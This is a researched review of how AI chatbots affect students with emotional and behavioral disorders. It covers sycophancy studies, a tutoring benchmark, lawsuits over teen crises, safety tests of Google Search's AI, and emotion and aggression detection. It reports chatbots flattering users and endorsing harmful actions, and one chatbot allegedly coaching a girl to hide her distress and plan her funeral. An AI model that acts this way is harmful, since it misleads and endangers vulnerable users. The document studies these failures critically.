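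Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not, makes replies that worsen challenging behavior more likely. It arises partly because developers train models using people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to earlier research summarized in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026).

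The best evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), who found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature.

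Three experiments with 2,405 adults then tested how sycophantic replies affect users. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, put things right or change their behavior, by 21% and 28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who got sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

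The participants were adults with an average age of 38, so the results can't be applied directly to a 12-year-old with EBD. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. In the live conversations, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the gap may therefore exist because criticism made people more apologetic. The researchers also measured what people intended to do about fairly minor disputes, but didn't follow up on what they did.

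Nobody has tested whether a sycophantic chatbot strengthens hostile attribution, but one exploratory result suggests how it might. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Sam is missing that point of view. The other boy may have been hurrying to the door and never noticed the binder.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. A student's enthusiasm for a chatbot that always takes his side is therefore weak evidence that it is good for him.

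A warm, human-like style, by contrast, did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The view a reply endorsed mattered more than how friendly it sounded. A chatbot can therefore be kind to Sam, and accept that he is angry, without agreeing that the boy did it on purpose. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) gives an example of such a reply, written by its contributors as an illustration and not tested. In it, a chatbot responds to a teenager who has fought with a jealous best friend. It offers words to use once both are calm, asks what would help the friend feel secure, and suggests talking to a trusted adult if the teenager feels stuck.

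A chatbot that casts doubt on every complaint could also do harm, by teaching Sam that reporting bullying is pointless. He may be right about the binder, since classmates sometimes provoke a student because he is known to explode. The chatbot can't find out what happened, so a useful reply would send him to an adult who can.

### Replies that feed an escalation

Geoff Colvin, a special educator, divides a serious outburst into seven phases: calm, trigger, agitation, acceleration, peak, de-escalation and recovery. For Sam, the essay is the trigger. In the agitation phase he taps his pencil, stares at the wall, and leaves sentences unfinished. During acceleration he tries to draw someone into a fight by arguing, swearing or refusing to work. At the peak he tears up the paper or lashes out. Afterwards he is confused and withdrawn for a while before he can work or talk about what happened.

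The right response depends on the phase. Early on, adults can give an agitated student some space, an easier task or a quiet place to sit. Once he is accelerating, they should use few words, avoid arguing, offer a simple choice and give him time to make it. They should wait to ask about his feelings or teach better choices until he has recovered and can take it in.

When a student is upset, an experienced aide would stop talking and step back, but a chatbot typically replies with several paragraphs of sympathy and coping strategies, ending with a question. If the student types that the chatbot is useless, it may apologize and ask what would help, which gives the student something new to attack. It answers every message within seconds for as long as the student keeps typing, and it can't see that the student has gone red and pushed their chair back.

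Colvin's model is a practical guide, and its phases are easier to identify afterwards than as they happen. It also seems to conflict with the advice on reinforcement, because giving an upset student a break can either calm him or reward him for getting upset. Timing resolves most of this conflict. An aide who notices the pencil tapping can prompt Sam to ask for a break before he threatens someone, so that the break rewards the request and not the threat. A chatbot that receives only what he types will often detect trouble only when he types the threat, after the better time for a break.

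Direct evidence of chatbots escalating students' distress is thin. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, argue that supportive replies can deepen a child's distress little by little, even when no single reply contains anything that a filter for abusive language would block. They built a detector that tracks how likely a model is to use words associated with negative emotion as it writes. In tests on an existing set of labeled dialogues, the detector scored a harmful dialogue above a safe one about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for a widely used safety filter and 50% for guessing. No children took part. The detector might also flag a helpful sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless", because it can't tell reinforcement of despair from ordinary empathy. (Suicidal and violent crises raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

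A study of university students is more reassuring. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) analyzed 16,986 messages between 261 undergraduates and an AI programming tutor. Frustration appeared in 8.6% of the students' messages, and about half of all negative states had lifted by the student's next message. But AI models labeled the emotions, and no person checked the labels. "Negative" meant the lowest third of all messages, which probably included a lot of mild irritation. The study also couldn't measure recovery in students who quit, because they sent no next message. Its finding that frustration usually passes therefore applies only to undergraduates who kept using the tutor, and students with EBD often quit when frustrated.

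### How well AI models handle challenging behavior

*TutorCaseBench* (October 2026) is the most direct test of how AI models respond to students who refuse, withdraw, get upset or fight with others. Researchers based mainly in South Korea started with 4,755 papers from a US government database of education research and narrowed them to 300 case-study papers that described individual students in some detail. AI models extracted what each student did, what set it off, and which responses from teachers had worked or failed. This material became the basis for 923 short dialogues between a tutor and a student, each ending with the challenging behavior.

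The benchmark gave each of 11 models the dialogue and one sentence about the task and setting, with no description of the student's needs. In 824 items the model had to write the tutor's next reply, and in 736 it had to write a plan for the coming weeks. An AI judge compared the answer with a checklist of approaches, usually two or three, that had worked for that student in the original case. An answer counted as a success if it met at least one item on the checklist. In a separate test, the models picked the best of four approaches.

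| Model | Immediate reply (%) | Long-term plan (%) | Both combined (%) | Picking from four options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 43.3 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5 | 35.2 | 52.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.0 | 40.1 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6 | 37.4 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 32.2 | 46.2 | 56.1 |
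| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.9 | 34.6 | 44.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 49.2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.4 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 51.7 | 27.4 | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.0 | 19.0 | 31.7 | 51.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score because of its long-term plans, although two other models scored very slightly higher on immediate replies. Every model did worse on plans than on replies. This is worrying for students with EBD because a reply that eases the immediate situation can still be the wrong choice over the following weeks.

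The models were much better at rejecting bad ideas than at working out what a particular student needed. When choosing between an approach that had worked for a student and one that had failed, they picked the right one 86% to 93% of the time. But the weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, used the phrase "take a deep breath" in half of its immediate replies, whoever the student was.

Asking a second chatbot would not always help. All 11 models got the same 17.5% of the four-option questions wrong, and on 40% of those questions they all chose the same wrong answer. These shared errors were most common in cases of conflict with other people, which many students with EBD struggle with.

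The researchers read 50 of the items that every model had failed and found four recurring patterns:

- Comforting a student when her belief needed checking. A student refused to present her work because she thought it was wrong, and called herself stupid. Her teacher's approach was to confirm that the work was accurate before she presented. The models assured her that mistakes were fine, so she would still have believed that she had made some.
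- Giving standard help that missed the real difficulty. A student with language-comprehension problems took "5 times more" to mean adding. He needed simpler words such as "double" and "triple", but the models corrected his answer or explained multiplication.
- Stepping in too much. A normally quiet student became nervous while co-teaching a science lesson. The teacher's part was to sit among the students and speak up only about errors in the content. The models kept coaching him to breathe, speak louder or start with a suggested sentence.
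- Keeping a task that needed changing. A student refused to read and disrupted independent work. The documented answer was a simpler activity, such as a crossword, coloring or journaling. The models tried to calm the student and return to the reading.

The last example also shows a weakness in the benchmark, which is that its checklists reward what one case study reported as effective and don't test whether a response fits the function of the behavior. If the student refused in order to escape reading, handing over a coloring page straight after the disruption could reinforce the refusal. The models' answer, to calm the student and go back to the reading, might then have been closer to a good BIP than the checklist's answer.

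When the researchers gave the models notes on what had and had not worked for up to three similar students, success on immediate replies rose by an average of 9.9 percentage points. Ten of the 11 models improved, and Llama 4 Maverick went from 41.0% to 64.8%, nearly matching the best scores achieved without examples. But the same kind of help lowered success on long-term plans by an average of 5.2 points, and seven models got worse. This is probably because another student's case can suggest a decent next sentence, while a plan for several weeks has to fit the particular student.

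These scores are a rough guide at best. The dialogues are synthetic, and some reviewers found them unnatural. Twelve university students checked a sample of the material against the source papers and rated most of it as at least partly supported. An AI judge scored the models' answers, and two other AI judges mostly agreed with it, but no person checked the scoring. An answer that missed the checklist was not necessarily harmful, since a different reply might have worked just as well. An answer could also meet one criterion and still be unhelpful in other ways.

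The cases cover a much wider group than students with EBD, including those with autism, learning disabilities or low grades, and there is no separate score for EBD. The screening excluded single-case experiments, which supply much of the best evidence on changing behavior. Newer models have replaced the leading ones in the table and would probably score higher, though nobody has shown by how much.

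### Predicting whether an intervention will work

Teachers may also ask a chatbot whether a plan is a good idea. *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge such plans. Its collection contains 1,492 accounts by 241 trainee teachers in Czech schools. Each account describes a student's challenging behavior, what the teacher did, and how it turned out. The students were most often 12 years old, and their most common diagnosis was ADHD, but the collection doesn't identify students with emotional and behavioral disorders as a group.

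Six AI models and five education experts read the situation and the intervention, but not the ending, and predicted whether the intervention would lead to long-term success, short-term success or failure. The best model, Qwen3-30B, was right 58% of the time. The other models scored as low as 46%, and the experts scored between 57% and 64%. All six were open models small enough for a school system to run on its own computers. Štefánik and colleagues left out the large commercial models that most teachers use, partly because schools may not be able to share sensitive classroom data with outside companies.

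The best model's 58% accuracy may overstate its ability. The paper reports that 31% of the test cases were failures, but its detailed error percentages are consistent with 58% accuracy only if the test contained 12 failures, 103 short-term successes and 185 long-term successes. With that mix, answering "long-term success" every time would have been correct in about 62% of cases, a higher score than the model and some of the experts achieved.

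On the same count, the model recognized 5 of the 12 failures. The most accurate expert recognized none and mistook 11 for short-term successes. Twelve cases are too few to show whether people or software recognize failures better, but they give no reason to rely on either to warn that a plan will fail.

The models mainly struggled to tell short-term from long-term success. On average they recognized only half of the long-term successes, while the experts recognized 72%, although the experts also mistook more than half of the short-term successes for lasting ones. For a student like Sam, this distinction matters most. Sending him to the office ends the threats within a minute and the class goes back to work, so it looks like a success until he is assigned another essay.

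## What happens when a student turns to a chatbot in a crisis or becomes attached to it?

If a chatbot handles Sam's refusals badly, he may lose a morning's work. The stakes are higher when a student tells it that she wants to die, or relies on it for company for months. Publicly known deaths and near-deaths linked to chatbots are few compared with the number of young people who use chatbots. Most details of these cases come from lawsuits that settled before trial or have barely begun. Tests with simulated teenagers have measured how often chatbots fail, but no students with EBD took part in them.

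### The Chromebook lawsuit

On November 2, 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, whom they call Emma, sued Google in a California state court. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) summarizes their complaint. They allege that she was a straight-A student with no history of mental illness until December 2025, when she began using AI Mode heavily on her school laptop. AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, runs on Google's Gemini models. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her parents allege that it convinced her she had major psychological disorders, gave her information about ending her life, coached her to hide her distress from her family, and helped her plan her funeral.

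The school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but Emma could still use the search engine, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Her lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that she never looked for a chatbot and that AI Mode appeared one day during a search. They also say she later asked AI Mode "how do i stop my addiction" to chatting with it.

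On March 17 the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". The lawyers say the alert went to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier and still received alerts because the software was misconfigured. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), describes a message from the school itself. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and saw her daughter writing a suicide note, and Emma's father intervened. Emma survived and now sees a therapist every week.

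A Google spokesperson told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. Google says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and attempts to get around them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replies that Emma could keep going back. AFP's report quotes nobody from the school. The claims include defective design, negligence and failure to warn, and no court had ruled on any of them when Bot Mutiny published its summary on November 6.

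The family's account is consistent with the chatbot causing Emma's crisis, with Emma using it more as she became depressed, or with her depression and chatbot use making each other worse. The full chat records could show whether Emma or the chatbot first mentioned a disorder or suicide, but the family has not published them. Nothing in the published allegations suggests that Emma had EBD. The case still matters for students with EBD because her school blocked the best-known chatbots but left one accessible, and because a student's distress can grow for months without disrupting class.

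Schools have little control over this feature. In the week of the lawsuit, Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools for schools by default. But a school that wants Google Search still has to accept AI with it because, as a company executive told the Times, "search and AI are deeply integrated". Kelly Gonez, a school board member in Los Angeles, called this a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Her district has reportedly used another company's app to block the AI summaries. On December 1, parents and students filed a separate class action in Texas, asking a federal court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products (Tech Justice Law, 2026, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*).

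### The Character.AI cases

Two earlier lawsuits over Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters, involved boys with diagnoses. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. According to her complaint, he saw a therapist five times in late 2023 and was diagnosed with anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, and the therapist did not know about the chatbot. The second condition, whose full name is disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, involves lasting irritability and frequent, severe outbursts, so many professionals would count a student who has it as having EBD.

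The second case, which a family filed in Texas in December 2024, involved a 17-year-old boy with autism, known in court papers as J.F. His parents alleged that he withdrew, lost weight, harmed himself, and became violent when they limited his screen time. They also alleged that a chatbot had expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents over such limits.

In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The ruling meant only that the claims could support a case if her allegations were true. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle multiple lawsuits. ABC 17 News reports that the settlements covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms. No court decided whether a chatbot caused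 any of the harm, and a settlement doesn't establish that it did.

Even if every allegation about the chatbots were wrong, these cases would suggest that schools should ask about chatbot use when they assess behavior. The adults around both boys saw irritability, withdrawal or fights over screens, which a school team could easily attribute to the diagnosis. A specialist who asks only about lessons, teachers and classmates during a functional behavior assessment (FBA) would not learn that a chatbot keeps a student up until three in the morning. Asking the student and his parents which chatbots he talks to and when takes about a minute.

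### How chatbots respond to simulated teenagers

The most detailed recent test covers the feature that Emma used. For *Google Search* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, set up accounts for children aged 11 and 15. Between May and July 2026, its researchers tried 652 mental health prompts on AI Mode and on AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. They judged that 214 of the prompts given to each feature called for a crisis line or a referral to medical care.

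| Prompts about | AI Overview gave a referral | AI Mode gave a referral |
|---|---|---|
| All topics that called for one | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

AI Mode met Common Sense Media's 95% minimum only for suicidal thoughts. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that closed in 2023. In 60 searches about substance use, they suggested talking to a trusted adult twice.

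Google objected that the researchers had used "ambiguous and contrived queries", according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). The objection is partly fair because the researchers chose the prompts, so the rates don't show how often real children get a bad answer. But some failures followed plain statements, such as a user saying that the shadows were talking to her. The tests also used consumer accounts, and school accounts may behave differently.

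AI Mode's 96% seems to conflict with Emma's story. Google may have improved the feature after March, or a test made of single searches and short sequences may be unable to reproduce the effect of thousands of messages. A referral also doesn't show that a response was safe, since a chatbot can give the number of a crisis line and then answer the dangerous question anyway. Emma's parents cite a different test, by the research group KORA, which they say found that the Gemini model released in December 2025 handled teenagers' mental health appropriately only 7% of the time. Because the two results differ so much, a school should ask what counted as a pass in each test before relying on either.

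For an earlier assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media researchers worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab to test ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI on 13 conditions, including behavior and conduct problems. The testing took four months, according to Klein (2025) in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*. When a tester stated a problem clearly in one message, the chatbots often gave a suitable reply. In longer conversations, where the signs came out gradually, the safeguards weakened and the chatbots missed warnings or drifted onto side issues. The main findings are descriptions rather than rates, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But OpenAI had acknowledged the same weakness in August 2025, writing that its safety training could become less reliable as a conversation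 got longer.

A long conversation can also help, because earlier messages give a model more evidence that something is wrong. In the Google test, AI Mode recognized a physical sign of an eating disorder because it could connect the question with earlier searches, while AI Overview suggested ordinary skin complaints. But earlier messages also give the model more of the student's own outlook to continue. After two months of messages about feeling hopeless, a hopeless reply fits the conversation better than it did on the first day.

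Indirect language is probably the larger problem for students with EBD. After a fight, Sam would be more likely to type "I'm done, you can all forget about me" than to say calmly that he is thinking about suicide, and AI Overview missed about half of the indirect statements. Unneeded referrals can also do harm, because a student who exaggerates daily and gets the same crisis number every time may have stopped reading it by the day he needs it. Common Sense Media argues that an unneeded referral does no harm, but the research it cites is on asking people about suicide and doesn't cover this situation.

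Products built for therapy can also be unsafe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five such apps. The researchers rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk and found that the apps were often no safer than general chatbots, but also identified a safer design.

Companies have added widely varying protections for teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which can alert a parent when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. When Common Sense Media tested Claude in 2025, Claude's terms required users to be adults and there was no teenage version. Parents and schools can switch off the Gemini app but not the AI inside Google Search. Most of these measures depend on the company knowing the user's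 age, and parents can receive alerts only if they have linked their account to the child's. Versions made for schools are not necessarily safe either. Common Sense Media tested the school version of Gemini in January 2026, rated it "High Risk" and called its emotional support unsafe, as it recalls in *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*.

### Why rejection may deepen attachment

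Attachment usually develops without any single alarming message. Common Sense Media lists signs for parents to watch for, such as a teenager who would rather talk to the chatbot than to people, or who gets upset when she can't reach it. Such attachment probably affects a minority of young people. *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that in a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, 9% were emotionally vulnerable and turned to AI for emotional connection, rising to 12% among those with financial difficulties. The published figures don't identify young people with EBD.

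There is good reason to expect a higher share among students with emotional and behavioral disorders. Trouble keeping relationships with peers and teachers is one of the characteristics in the legal definition of emotional disturbance. Under the matching law, people tend to divide their attempts between sources of comfort or company in proportion to how often each source provides it. If a student gets comfort or good company 20 times in a week from a chatbot and 20 times from people, we would expect him to divide his attempts about equally. If classmates avoid him and people comfort him only twice, the predicted share going to the chatbot rises to 20/22, or 91%, even though the chatbot comforts him no more often than before.

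The pattern can then reinforce itself. A student who approaches classmates less often has fewer chances to succeed and less practice at controlling the behaviors that put classmates off, such as interrupting or reacting badly to losing. A chatbot doesn't get bored, take offense or choose another partner for the science project. It also spares the student the risk of another rejection, so it offers escape as well as company. This is an inference from behavioral research, and nobody appears to have tested it with students who have EBD. It could also be wrong for some of them, such as a student who rehearses an apology with a chatbot and then delivers it to a classmate.

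Students can become attached to a chatbot even if it refuses to play a boyfriend or girlfriend. Common Sense Media tested both of Google's search features with about 500 prompts on crushes, loneliness and over-reliance, and found that both made clear they were AI, declined romance, and pointed lonely users toward other people. Yet Emma's parents describe months of compulsive use of one of those features, and their published account includes no romance.

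### When the chatbot disappears

In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. It made Moxie, a robot costing about $800 that talked with children aged 5 to 10 to help them practice social and emotional skills. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so families learned that it would soon stop working. Parents posted videos of children crying as they heard the news or said goodbye. The company wrote a letter to help parents explain the closure, and later released software that let owners with technical skills keep their robots running.

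The videos show that some young children grieved, but not how many or for how long, because parents are more likely to film a crying child than one who isn't upset. Still, a school could cause a similar loss by letting a license expire. A district might also block a chatbot for good safety reasons, as Los Angeles did when it restricted student AI use in 2026, without knowing which students relied on it.

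A student with EBD may act out after losing a chatbot. Taking it away ends a source of reinforcement, so staff could see problem behavior surge at first, as it sometimes does when adults stop rewarding threats. Garcia's complaint describes a more serious version of this risk. She had taken away her son's phone after trouble at school, a few days before he died. This does not show that losing the chatbot caused his death, but it is a reason to stay close to a student in the days after a chatbot is removed. Fear of the student's reaction should not stop a parent from removing the chatbot when a child is in danger. Where there is no immediate danger, adults can reduce use in steps and arrange a replacement, such as ten minutes each morning with an aide the student likes. Character.AI also phased out access, limiting users under 18 to two hours of chat a day before ending it.

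### Does emotional use make students worse?

Research on larger groups is consistent with the lawsuits, but it can't establish cause. *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026) describes an association between some student uses of AI and worse mental health and well-being. AI could be doing harm, perhaps by replacing sleep or friends. Students who are already unhappy could also be turning to AI for comfort. Or something else, such as bullying or a long waiting list for therapy, could both make students unhappy and lead them to use a chatbot.

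Some evidence supports the last two explanations. Vilcarino reports that young people who used AI for mental health problems were more likely to face barriers to professional care, and that 46% had turned to it after a parent or caregiver did not support them. These young people were already in difficulty when they turned to AI, though it may still have made things worse.

Experiments have not settled whether heavy chatbot use harms people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. To find out, researchers could help a randomly chosen group of students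 cut down and compare them with the rest, or measure the same students every few weeks to see whether heavier use comes before or after they become lonelier and less sociable. For students with EBD, they would also need to count absences and behavior incidents, since these are often the first signs of trouble.

### Telling software what they tell nobody else

The best argument against keeping chatbots away from distressed students is that some will tell a machine what they would not tell a person. In 1998, Charles Turner and colleagues reported in *Science* that boys aged 15 to 19 admitted to more violence, drug use and stigmatized sexual behavior when they answered questions on a computer than on a paper form. A student with EBD has extra reasons to stay quiet with adults, since in his experience telling a teacher that he wants to hurt himself or somebody else may lead to a search, a suspension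 or a call to the police.

In the survey Vilcarino describes, 69% of young people who used AI for mental health problems said it had helped, and 59% said it had encouraged them to seek professional help or a crisis service. But 37% relied on AI alone and did not seek professional help, and we can't tell from the survey whether they would otherwise have talked to a counselor or to nobody.

A disclosure is useful only if it leads to help. According to her parents, Emma told AI Mode that she was planning her own funeral, and none of Google's products sent an alert. The warning came from separate software that scanned a document, and the lawyers say it reached someone who no longer worked at the school. But if students knew that every message went to the principal, many would stop disclosing anything. A reasonable compromise is to tell them in advance, in plain words, which kinds of message an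 adult will see and who that adult is. Some will then hold back, but those who disclose will not later discover that someone was secretly reading.

### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York also requires companies to regularly remind users of any age that they are not talking to a human. In California, a company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. California also lets people who have been harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while in New York the attorney general enforces the law.

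Emma's parents are suing partly under the California law, and much may depend on which AI systems it covers. The law applies to systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Google can argue that AI Mode is a search tool. The family can answer that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that a girl who sent it thousands of messages a month was not just searching. The court may also have to decide whether the law protects a student in North Carolina, and Emma's heavy use began a month before it took effect.

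The reminders will probably do little for a student who is already attached, because he knows he is talking to software and prefers it. The crisis procedures could do more, but they direct the user to help, and the law doesn't require the company to tell a parent or a school. If Sam closes the message with the crisis number, the company may have met its legal duty to respond to the crisis even though no adult who knows him is aware of it.

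## Can AI tell when a student is upset or about to become aggressive?

Software can pick up signs that often accompany distress, such as a raised voice or sudden movement. It is much worse at identifying what a particular student feels or predicting what they will do next. The best research on predicting aggression was done with autistic young people in psychiatric hospitals. Studies in classrooms and studies of young children with behavior problems are newer and small. None tested an alert system at school with students who have EBD. Aggression is rare in any given minute of class, so most alerts from even a fairly accurate detector would be false alarms.

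### What the software learns from

Face systems find the eyes, brows and mouth in each video frame and pass the image to a neural network. Voice systems use pitch, loudness and pace, and text systems use the words. Wearable sensors record movement, heart rate and electrodermal activity (changes in the skin's conductance as a person sweats).

The labels that developers train these systems on usually record what an observer thought the person felt, or what an actor was trying to show. In RAVDESS, a widely used set of recordings, 24 actors speak two fixed sentences in different emotional tones. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) notes that the faces traditionally used in research are also posed. A system can therefore score well by learning how adults act out anger, which may look nothing like a student in the minute before he tears up his essay.

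Supporters hope teachers can use such readings to adjust a lesson when a student is bored or frustrated. Rojas Vistorte, Deroncele-Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence to assess emotions in learning environments*, reviewed 41 studies and called the approach promising. But every study either collected data at only one point in time or used an existing database, so none could show that emotion-reading software helped students do better over time.

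### Do faces show feelings?

The main scientific objection is that facial movements don't reliably reveal what a person feels. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reached this conclusion after reviewing more than 1,000 published findings. *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, from the Association for Psychological Science, says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry and also scowl when they aren't. Software that treated a scowl as anger would miss about three-quarters of angry moments and flag students who were only concentrating.

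Even professional actors express the same emotion in different ways. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Their expressions were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise, and not for anger.

The strongest reply is that earlier research used too few emotions and too little data. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to short videos and reporting how they felt. The average expression for each video predicted the average reported feeling well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, but predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. Most participants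 were adults, and the researchers instructed participants to use their faces expressively. The lead author works at Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-reading software.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Viewers' faces may show that a film scene makes most of them sad, but a teacher needs to know whether one student is angry now, and that student may be hiding it.

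Emotion recognition systems also make more errors for some groups than for others. Lauren Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems, and both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. One rated Black players as angrier even after she accounted for how much they smiled. Adults who label training data can introduce the same error, since Amy Halberstadt and colleagues (2020) found that trainee teachers mistook Black children's expressions for anger more often than white children's. Accuracy also depends on age. Ayanna Howard, Cha Zhang and Eric Horvitz (2017) noted that commercial services were trained mainly on adult faces, and they raised overall recognition by 17.3% by adding a model specialized for children. Microsoft, which made one of the systems Rhue tested, announced in 2022 that it would stop offering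 emotion inference in its face service.

The clearest evidence on disability concerns autism. *Beyond the Outburst* (2026) describes findings that autistic children's internal arousal may not match what they express, so a child who looks calm may be in serious distress. This weakens the case for cameras and is the best argument for wearables, which could detect a racing heart that adults can't see.

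### Predicting aggression from a wristband

In 2019, Matthew Goodwin and colleagues tested whether software could predict aggression in 20 autistic young people aged 6 to 17 on one psychiatric ward. Each wore a wristband that recorded heart activity, skin conductance and movement while researchers noted every act of aggression toward others. The software used the previous three minutes of signals to predict whether aggression would follow in the next minute.

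Researchers score such predictions with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen moment before aggression a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other moment. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Goodwin's team reached 0.71 with one model for all patients and 0.84 with a separate model for each patient.

*Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2023) was the larger follow-up, by a team that included Goodwin. It covered 497 hours of observation of 70 autistic patients aged 5 to 19 in four hospitals. The best overall method scored 0.80 when predicting aggression three minutes ahead, and 0.77 for patients whose data was not used in training.

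This result has three limitations. "Three minutes ahead" means that an episode would begin within the next three minutes, so staff might get only ten seconds' notice. Only 9% of the 6,665 episodes were aggression toward other people. Most were self-injury, and the rest were tantrums and meltdowns. The best models also used staff records of recent episodes as well as wristband data. *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* (Romani, D'Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports that without those records, the top score for new patients fell from 0.82 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the software mostly learned something nurses on the ward already know, that a patient who has just had an outburst is likely to have another.

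The way researchers split data between training and testing can also inflate results. *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026), from a team at Vanderbilt University, describes clinic sessions with 15 autistic children and teenagers. Clinicians deliberately caused mild agitation, for example by taking away a favorite item, and stopped at the first sign of it. When the team trained a model on some blocks of time and tested it on others, it scored 0.724 at the moment a clinician could first see agitation and 0.608 thirty seconds earlier. When they split the same data at random, the score rose to 0.994, because neighboring moments are nearly identical and the test data therefore contained near copies of the training data. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* (2025)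 repeats a claim of 99% accuracy from five autistic children, but that figure means little until we know how the researchers split the data.

The Vanderbilt result also suggests that an ordinary smartwatch may not be enough. Most of the useful signal came from a microphone clipped to the child's clothes. Among the seven children with full watch data, the watch alone scored 0.56. A school would therefore have to record a student's voice all day, and probably his classmates' voices too.

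### From the ward to the classroom

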